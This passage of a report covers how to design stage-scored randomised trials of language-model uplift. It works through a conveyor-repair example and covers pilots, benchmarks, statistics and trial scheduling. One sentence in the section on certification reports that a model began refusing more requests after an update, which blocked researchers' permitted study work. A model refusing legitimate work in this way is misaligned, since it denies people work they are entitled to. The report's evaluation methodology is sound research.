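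In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This fits the idea that the lower scores came from copying answers, but people chose how to use the tool. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, which the tool can't have caused directly. Careful or confident people were probably more likely to work alone. Randomly assigning some participants to a version that gives only hints would be a better test.

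The trials also can't show that AI made anyone less capable than before. The control group had just practised about a dozen problems alone, and the AI group may have missed that practice. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by skipping problems. A nurse or technician with something at stake might try harder. All the tests took place within minutes, but Knowledge at Wharton describes another study in which students learning a game could call up AI help whenever they liked, and they were still at a disadvantage weeks after training ended.

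#### Why some groups did better afterwards

Brosch and colleagues found no such harm. Right after each task, their apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT scored at least as well on these questions as the others, and better after several of the tasks, though the questions measured only immediate understanding. Unlike the people who typed "answer?", these apprentices faced long problems on which even assisted users fell well short of full marks. Many of the unaided apprentices had left tasks blank, so they had little to learn from.

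A trial with about 100 law students in Minnesota had a similar result, according to *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers' article in the National Law Review. The students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem, and then revised their memos. One group used AI for the summary and wrote much better summaries than the control group. That group also did better at the application stage, when nobody had AI.

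The AI group's lead in the application stage may not reflect retained skill. Students who had used AI began that stage with better summaries, and the researchers think better first-stage work improved the work that built on it. They could test this by giving every student the same summary before the application stage. If the AI group still did better, its students would have learned something from the first stage; otherwise, their lead came from the better summaries.

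At the last stage, everyone used AI to revise. Weak memos tended to improve and strong ones often got worse. AI may well dilute good reasoning, but unusually high and low scores tend to move towards the average on a second attempt anyway. Because no group revised without AI, it is impossible to tell how much of the change AI caused.

### Which results can support a gap share

The studies differ a great deal in how close they come to providing the three comparable scores that a gap share needs.

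| Study | Expert benchmark | Separate results | Risk of a measurement ceiling | Basis for a gap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosch and colleagues, apprentices | None | Three tasks | Low | None |
| Wiles and colleagues, consultants | Data scientists without AI | Three tasks | Low where a large gap remained | Good for each task, but many people submitted nothing |
| Vendraminelli and colleagues, articles | Web analysts, with and without AI | Planning and writing | Possible in planning | Good for each stage |
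| Zhang and colleagues, biology | Experts on four of eight task sets | Eight task sets | Low for beginners without models | Weak, because time limits differed |
| Autor and colleagues, patents | None separate from the participants | Drafting and unaided review | Unclear | None |
| Liu and colleagues, persistence | None | Practice and final questions | Some in reading, where the control group solved 89% | None |

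Only the consultant and article studies can support claims about how much of the gap between non-specialists and experts a model closes, and in both studies that share varies between parts of the work. Zhang and colleagues' result supports the narrower claim that beginners with models and plenty of time can outscore experts who have half an hour and no models.

The article study also requires a choice of expert benchmark that the other studies don't, because its web analysts worked both with and without AI. Suppose outsiders improve from 40 to 70 with AI, while insiders score 80 without it and 90 with it. The gap share is 30/40, or 75%, if the benchmark is insiders without AI, and 30/50, or 60%, if it is insiders with AI. The first figure shows how close outsiders with AI come to the work that experts do today. The second is more useful to a company that plans to give everyone the tool, because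 its experts will improve too.

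## Designing a stage-scored trial of language-model assistance

To show where a language model helps and how close it brings people to expert performance, a trial needs a separate score for each stage, random assignment within each level of training, and benchmarks for experts and for the model alone. Researchers could run such a trial on a harmless procedure, such as finding and repairing a fault in a small conveyor belt at a technical college. In this example, which uses invented numbers, participants have three hours, tools, spare parts, a manual and a web browser. The assisted group can also ask a language model questions and send it photographs.

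### Stages and critical steps

The researchers begin by dividing the repair into stages and deciding which steps are critical.

| Stage | Pass criterion | Critical step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the fault | The written description says when the belt stops and when it runs | None |
| 2. Make the machine safe | The power is off before the cover opens | Locking the power switch |
| 3. Locate the fault | The participant names the faulty part and has a meter reading to support it | None |
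| 4. Repair the machine | The new part is the right one, and its wiring matches the diagram | None |
| 5. Prove the repair | The belt carries a load for ten minutes | Testing the emergency stop |

The endpoint is a working belt within three hours, with both critical steps done. Diagnosis isn't a critical step, because a participant who gets it wrong can see that the belt still stops and can look again. Stage three requires a meter reading so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a diagnosis. Someone who swaps parts until the belt runs fails that stage but can still reach the endpoint.

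Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, put safety first among their criteria for choosing a procedure. The materials should be harmless, and no likely mistake should create a hazard. This conveyor runs on 24 volts, so an observer can record that a participant forgot to lock the switch and let them carry on.

### What happened at Los Alamos

In the pilot, each of the ten participants had up to two attempts at a three-day procedure. For each day, the table shows how many participants passed, out of those who attempted it.

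| | Internet only, first attempt | Internet only, second attempt | With the model, first attempt | With the model, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Day two | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Day three | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Finished all three days | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Finished, and the sample passed a laboratory test | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

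The paper's text mentions only one additional person in the internet group who finished on the second attempt, but its individual participant records show two. One of those two people's samples failed the laboratory test, which may explain the difference.

Eight of the nine failures happened on day two. Nobody failed day three, but two of the seven finished samples, one from each group, failed the laboratory test, so some work had met the daily criteria without achieving the goal. If we count only samples that passed the test, the model group led by two people to one after the first attempt, instead of three to one.

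The second attempts are hard to compare. Two people in the internet group restarted from day two, while everyone else who tried again started from day one. Specialists also advised people before they tried again.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend procedures that few or none of the control group can finish, a property they call "resolution". They say this procedure had low resolution because volunteers without AI mostly completed it, though some had help. They also recommend "segmentation", which means letting people attempt each part even after failing the one before. On the first attempt, segmentation would have given day-three results for all five people in the internet group instead of one.

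One suggestion for making a procedure harder is to add constraints such as limited time or mislabelled samples, which people without AI might find hard to diagnose. This could bias a trial if researchers choose an obstacle because they expect a language model to get people past it. They will then find uplift that might not exist in the ordinary procedure. It is safer to choose obstacles using human scores alone, before anyone has tried the model on them.

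### Piloting the faults

For the conveyor, the researchers could prepare a dozen faults, such as a loose connection or a failed sensor. Ten apprentices without AI and ten qualified technicians would try to locate each one. The researchers would keep a fault if two to seven of the apprentices and at least nine of the technicians located it.

Ten people are too few to measure a pass rate precisely, but they are enough to screen out faults that nearly all or almost no apprentices could locate. A fault that half of all apprentices could locate would meet the apprentice rule about 93% of the time. One that 95% could locate would meet it about 1% of the time, and one that 2% could locate, less than 2% of the time.

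The researchers also need to pilot the tool. In early sessions at Los Alamos, volunteers found a version of ChatGPT with video and audio distracting and mostly relied on its text. The final version used a text-only model, but its answers were so long that some participants said reading them slowed their work. Interface problems like these could hide a model's benefit, and they are much easier to fix before the trial begins.

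### A continuous run and prepared starts

On the first day of the conveyor trial, each participant works through a whole repair without help from staff. This continuous run measures how well people do from start to finish, including how they cope with their own earlier mistakes.

On the second day, participants attempt each stage separately, with a different fault each time, on a machine that staff have prepared. For stage three, they get an accurate description of the fault and a machine that is already safe. For stage four, staff tell them which part has failed. This lets everyone attempt every stage without staff having to help someone who is stuck.

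Prepared starts can't measure end-to-end success. Suppose unassisted apprentices pass the five stages 90%, 80%, 50%, 80% and 85% of the time, and the model raises only the third rate, to 70%. If people had to pass every stage and their results were independent across stages, 24% would finish without the model and 34% with it. The real figures could be lower, because people run out of time or act on a misleading description they wrote themselves. They could be higher if the same people tend to fail several stages.

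Prepared starts can also hide harm caused by the model. If it gives a confident but wrong diagnosis, a participant in the continuous run may replace a working sensor and waste an hour. This can't happen to a participant given the prepared start for stage four, because staff tell them which part is faulty.

The researchers randomly assign assistance again on the second day, balancing the new groups so that each has the same share of people who used the model on the first day. They can then compare people who had the model only on the first day with people who didn't have it on either day. This shows whether using the model taught people anything they could apply without it.

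### Recruiting people and assigning the model

The researchers recruit beginners with no electrical training, second-year apprentices (the partly trained users) and qualified technicians. Job titles are only a rough guide to skill, so each participant first tries to locate a simple fault unaided, and the researchers record the score before assigning anyone to a group.

For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends random assignment in blocks. For example, in each block of four apprentices with similar scores, two are randomly chosen to get the model. This prevents the stronger apprentices from ending up mostly in one group by chance.

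Participants' experience with AI also matters. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of this kind. One, from an AI company, expected little uplift for people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The conveyor trial could train all participants until they can send the model a clear photograph and check its answer against the manual. The result would then apply to trained users, and uplift may be smaller for new users.

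The two groups should differ only in their access to the model, which is hard to arrange. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't robotics experts worked in two randomly chosen teams to make a robot dog fetch a ball, and only one team had Claude. The team with Claude was faster in the opening phase, before anyone had used Claude, because it happened to get the robot's only dedicated controller while the other team had to download a phone app.

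A web browser can also give the control group AI help. In a study described in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people tried to reproduce published research with or without an AI agent. Both groups worked in identical computing environments, and the unassisted participants had to add a short code to every Google search to turn off the AI summaries. People can forget to add the code, so the conveyor trial should block the summaries automatically and keep a record of searches.

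### Benchmarks for experts and the model

Qualified technicians provide the expert benchmark. They repair the same faults with the same tools and time limit, and the researchers give a random half of them access to the model.

A small expert group makes the gap share imprecise. Suppose the model raises apprentices' pass rate at stage three from 50% to 70%, and 27 of 30 unassisted technicians pass. The model closes 20 of the 40 percentage points between the two groups, so the gap share is 50%. The confidence interval for the technicians' pass rate runs from about 73% to 98%, and that uncertainty alone could put the gap share between 42% and about 85%. With 100 technicians and the same 90% pass rate, the range would be 44% to 62%.

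The model can't use a meter, so to test it alone, the researchers need an operator who follows its instructions literally and reports readings, but adds no judgement. If an instruction is to measure a point that doesn't exist, the operator says so and waits. Researchers can compare the model's result with the apprentices' results to see whether the apprentices use the model well.

The benchmark must use the same model version as the participants. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a follow-up to the robot experiment in which a Claude model worked on its own. According to AI Beat's *project fetch phase two* (2026), the model finished four tasks in under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. But the team with Claude had used Opus 4.1, and the model working alone was the newer Opus 4.7. The difference therefore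 doesn't show how much time people lost by working with the model, because the newer version might have made the team faster too.

### Recording what people do

The record should include participants' questions, the model's answers, and what participants then did with the machine. An apprentice may ask for three sensors, including the right one, and then fit the wrong one. Giving credit for the request would place the failure at the wrong stage, as happened in the 2025 laboratory trial. For the conveyor, a camera above the bench and a log of meter readings would show each attempt in order, including errors the apprentice later corrected.

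A trial needs to measure the quality of the work as well as the time it takes, because time alone can favour the worse result. The robot team without Claude wrote its control program faster, but the program showed the operator only occasional still images. The team with Claude took longer to write its program, which streamed live video.

Researchers should also record any help they give participants. The organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after it had struggled for a long time to connect to its robot. That team completed six of eight tasks and the team with Claude completed seven, so the totals barely reflect the largest difference Anthropic observed, which was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The conveyor trial avoids this problem by recording a failure at the time limit and saving any teaching for the end.

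Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend having several observers independently take notes on what people do rather than what they seem to be thinking. A short questionnaire can cover what the notes leave out. After every run, the participants in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reported what had blocked them.

### Blinding and a written plan

Apprentices know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers must decide whether to treat this as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. Either way, scorers needn't know who had the model. They can judge photographs of the finished wiring and a log of the belt's movement without seeing the chat. They should first practise by all scoring the same examples, as flight instructors do. The 2026 guidelines suggest a reliability between scorers of at least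 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish a plan that names one primary outcome, in this case whether apprentices locate the fault from a prepared start on day two. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90 people per group for 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting the resulting rise in end-to-end success, from 24% to 34%, would take about 340 per group. End-to-end success is still worth reporting with a confidence interval, but a trial with 90 people per group is too small to detect that rise reliably.

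The plan also specifies who counts as having started, what happens if someone leaves, and which comparisons are exploratory. Under the guidelines, researchers should be able to state each finding's population, tool, comparison and uncertainty. With 155 apprentices per group, a complete claim might be that access to a named version of the model raised the share who located the fault by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 31) compared with a manual and web search.

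### Description or a strict threshold?

Romero-Severson and colleagues would object to much of this plan. They argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They want researchers to collect detailed observations at each segment and give them as much weight as the numbers.

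The 2026 guidelines recommend a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's causal effects, because early false positives could mislead a young field. The Los Alamos pilot, with five people per group, could not have met this threshold. Even if everyone with the model had finished and everyone without it had failed, the two-sided p-value would have been about 0.008.

Random assignment and larger groups can account for differences between people, so those differences are a weak reason not to run a trial. A stronger reason to begin by observing and describing is that researchers may not yet know what to count. If they planned a trial without first watching people work, they probably wouldn't think to record how often a model tells people to press a button that doesn't exist. Closely observing a few participants can reveal such a problem, and a larger trial can then measure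 how common it is.

Even a trial meant only to describe results needs enough people to observe rare successes. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest sizing the assisted group by how persistent the user of concern is. If that person has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 people. It is also unclear why someone's chance of giving up should match their chance of succeeding.

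The stricter threshold also raises the number of apprentices needed from about 90 per group to about 155. If the researchers could recruit only 90 per group, they would miss a real 20-point gain about half the time. That may be acceptable for a company deciding whether to buy a tool. In a safety assessment, missing a real effect can be worse than a false alarm, so it is often more useful to check whether the confidence interval rules out a gain large enough to matter.

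One trial can combine the two approaches, and it is sensible to use description to choose the outcomes and a planned test for the main one. The guidelines also recommend interviews and chat logs, and grading evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of just significant or not. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research.

Comparing levels of training is the most demanding part of the design. If 310 apprentices are enough to detect a 20-point gain, a trial needs about 1,240 people in total, at the same significance threshold and power, to detect a 20-point difference in gain between apprentices and beginners. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language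 Models* (2026) lists several earlier trials with between eight and 15 people or teams. Most research teams will therefore have to report each group's gain separately and leave open whether the gains differ.

### How often to run trials

A conveyor trial with ten machines and 310 apprentices would take 62 working days, or about three months. Laboratory trials take much longer. In his essay for METR, Luca Righetti says the 2025 laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He estimates that one leading biology benchmark cost $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. He argues that skilled staff, especially people who can manage the operation, are scarcer than money.

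AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of every model isn't feasible. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from releases, and using them to check how well quicker benchmark tests predict what people can do. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using a few large trials to find the points where uplift occurs, then building repeatable tests of those points to run on each new model.

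Righetti acknowledges that a six-monthly schedule works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. If anyone can download the model, a worrying result may come too late. The schedule is also unsuitable if even a few months of extra risk would be unacceptable.

Righetti suggests a continuous trial when decision-makers need constant evidence, with new people recruited as new models appear. Some of these recruits would always need to work unassisted. People are becoming more familiar with AI, and the faults or the teaching at the college may change, so researchers who compared this year's assisted apprentices with last year's unassisted ones could mistake those changes for an effect of the new model.

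### Novices or experts?

Critics of the laboratory trial's focus on beginners argue that uplift for experts matters more and appears sooner. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before beginners do. If safety decisions depend on beginners succeeding, the warning could come years late. People with some training may also benefit early, since a model might supply the one piece of knowledge they lack.

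The main reply is that beginners far outnumber experts, so a small effect on beginners could matter more in total. Experts also may not always benefit first. A technician who can already locate every fault has little to gain from a model's advice, but an apprentice may gain a lot. The order probably depends on the task, and a trial that includes people with several levels of training can test it.

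Experts are hard to compare with one another because two qualified people may have very different experience. In a crossover trial, each technician repairs one fault with the model and a similar one without it, and half of them use the model first. Differences between technicians then largely cancel out. If technicians' repair times on the two faults have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs only a fifth as many people as a trial with separate groups, such as 40 technicians instead of 200.

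The method assumes that the first repair doesn't affect the second. But a technician who learns a new way of testing circuits from the model will still know it when working unaided, which would make the model seem less useful than it is. Technicians also need harder faults than apprentices do, because nine out of ten technicians already pass the apprentices' test. Righetti expects trials with expert teams on new research to be even harder to run, because researchers must define success for work nobody has done before, but he thinks researchers should start piloting designs now.

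Apprentices are the best main group for this report's question. They are easier to recruit than experts, they have enough skill to try out a model's suggestions, and the faults chosen in the pilot leave them room to improve.

### What transfers from certification

The conveyor trial takes much of its design from aviation, nuclear licensing and medicine, including its observable limits, critical steps and mix of linked and separate stages. These methods work less well when users can choose their own route. A nuclear operator has an approved procedure, so examiners can list its steps in advance. But an apprentice can locate an electrical fault either by measuring outwards from the power supply or by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining section and ruling out half of it. Examiners using a checklist based on the first method would fail people who used the second correctly.

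The conveyor trial therefore scores the result of each stage and records the method separately. A step can be critical only if every valid route includes it. Before the trial, the researchers can ask several technicians to repair the same fault in different ways, then check that every repair passes under the score sheet. A pass mark based on how technicians usually work may undervalue an unusual route that the model suggests.

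A trial can cover only a few tasks, however many routes its score sheet allows. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others. A model that doesn't help an apprentice with a failed sensor might help a lot with a software fault. Examiners also have to sample tasks, but they can choose from a known list of duties, whereas nobody has a complete list of what people might do with a language model.

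Changes to the model are a more serious difficulty, because a company can update a language model without telling the researchers. Another interviewee said that while the team was preparing its study, the model began refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The conveyor researchers should arrange access to a fixed version and run the same few test questions every morning to detect changes. If the model changes anyway, random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect of access to the changing service, but not of the effect of any single version.

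An unassisted control group may become hard to find. *Cyborg evals* quotes a METR update from February 2026 in which 30% to 50% of surveyed software developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If people withhold the tasks where AI helps most, results from the remaining tasks will understate its benefit. Both *Cyborg evals* and *we need to get serious about uplift studies* propose comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one.

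That comparison is easier to run, but it measures only the improvement from one model to the next. If each of five successive models raised apprentices' pass rate by 4 percentage points, each comparison would show only a small gain, although the total would be 20 points. Keeping even a small unassisted group, with the same faults and the same entry test each time, would let researchers see the total.
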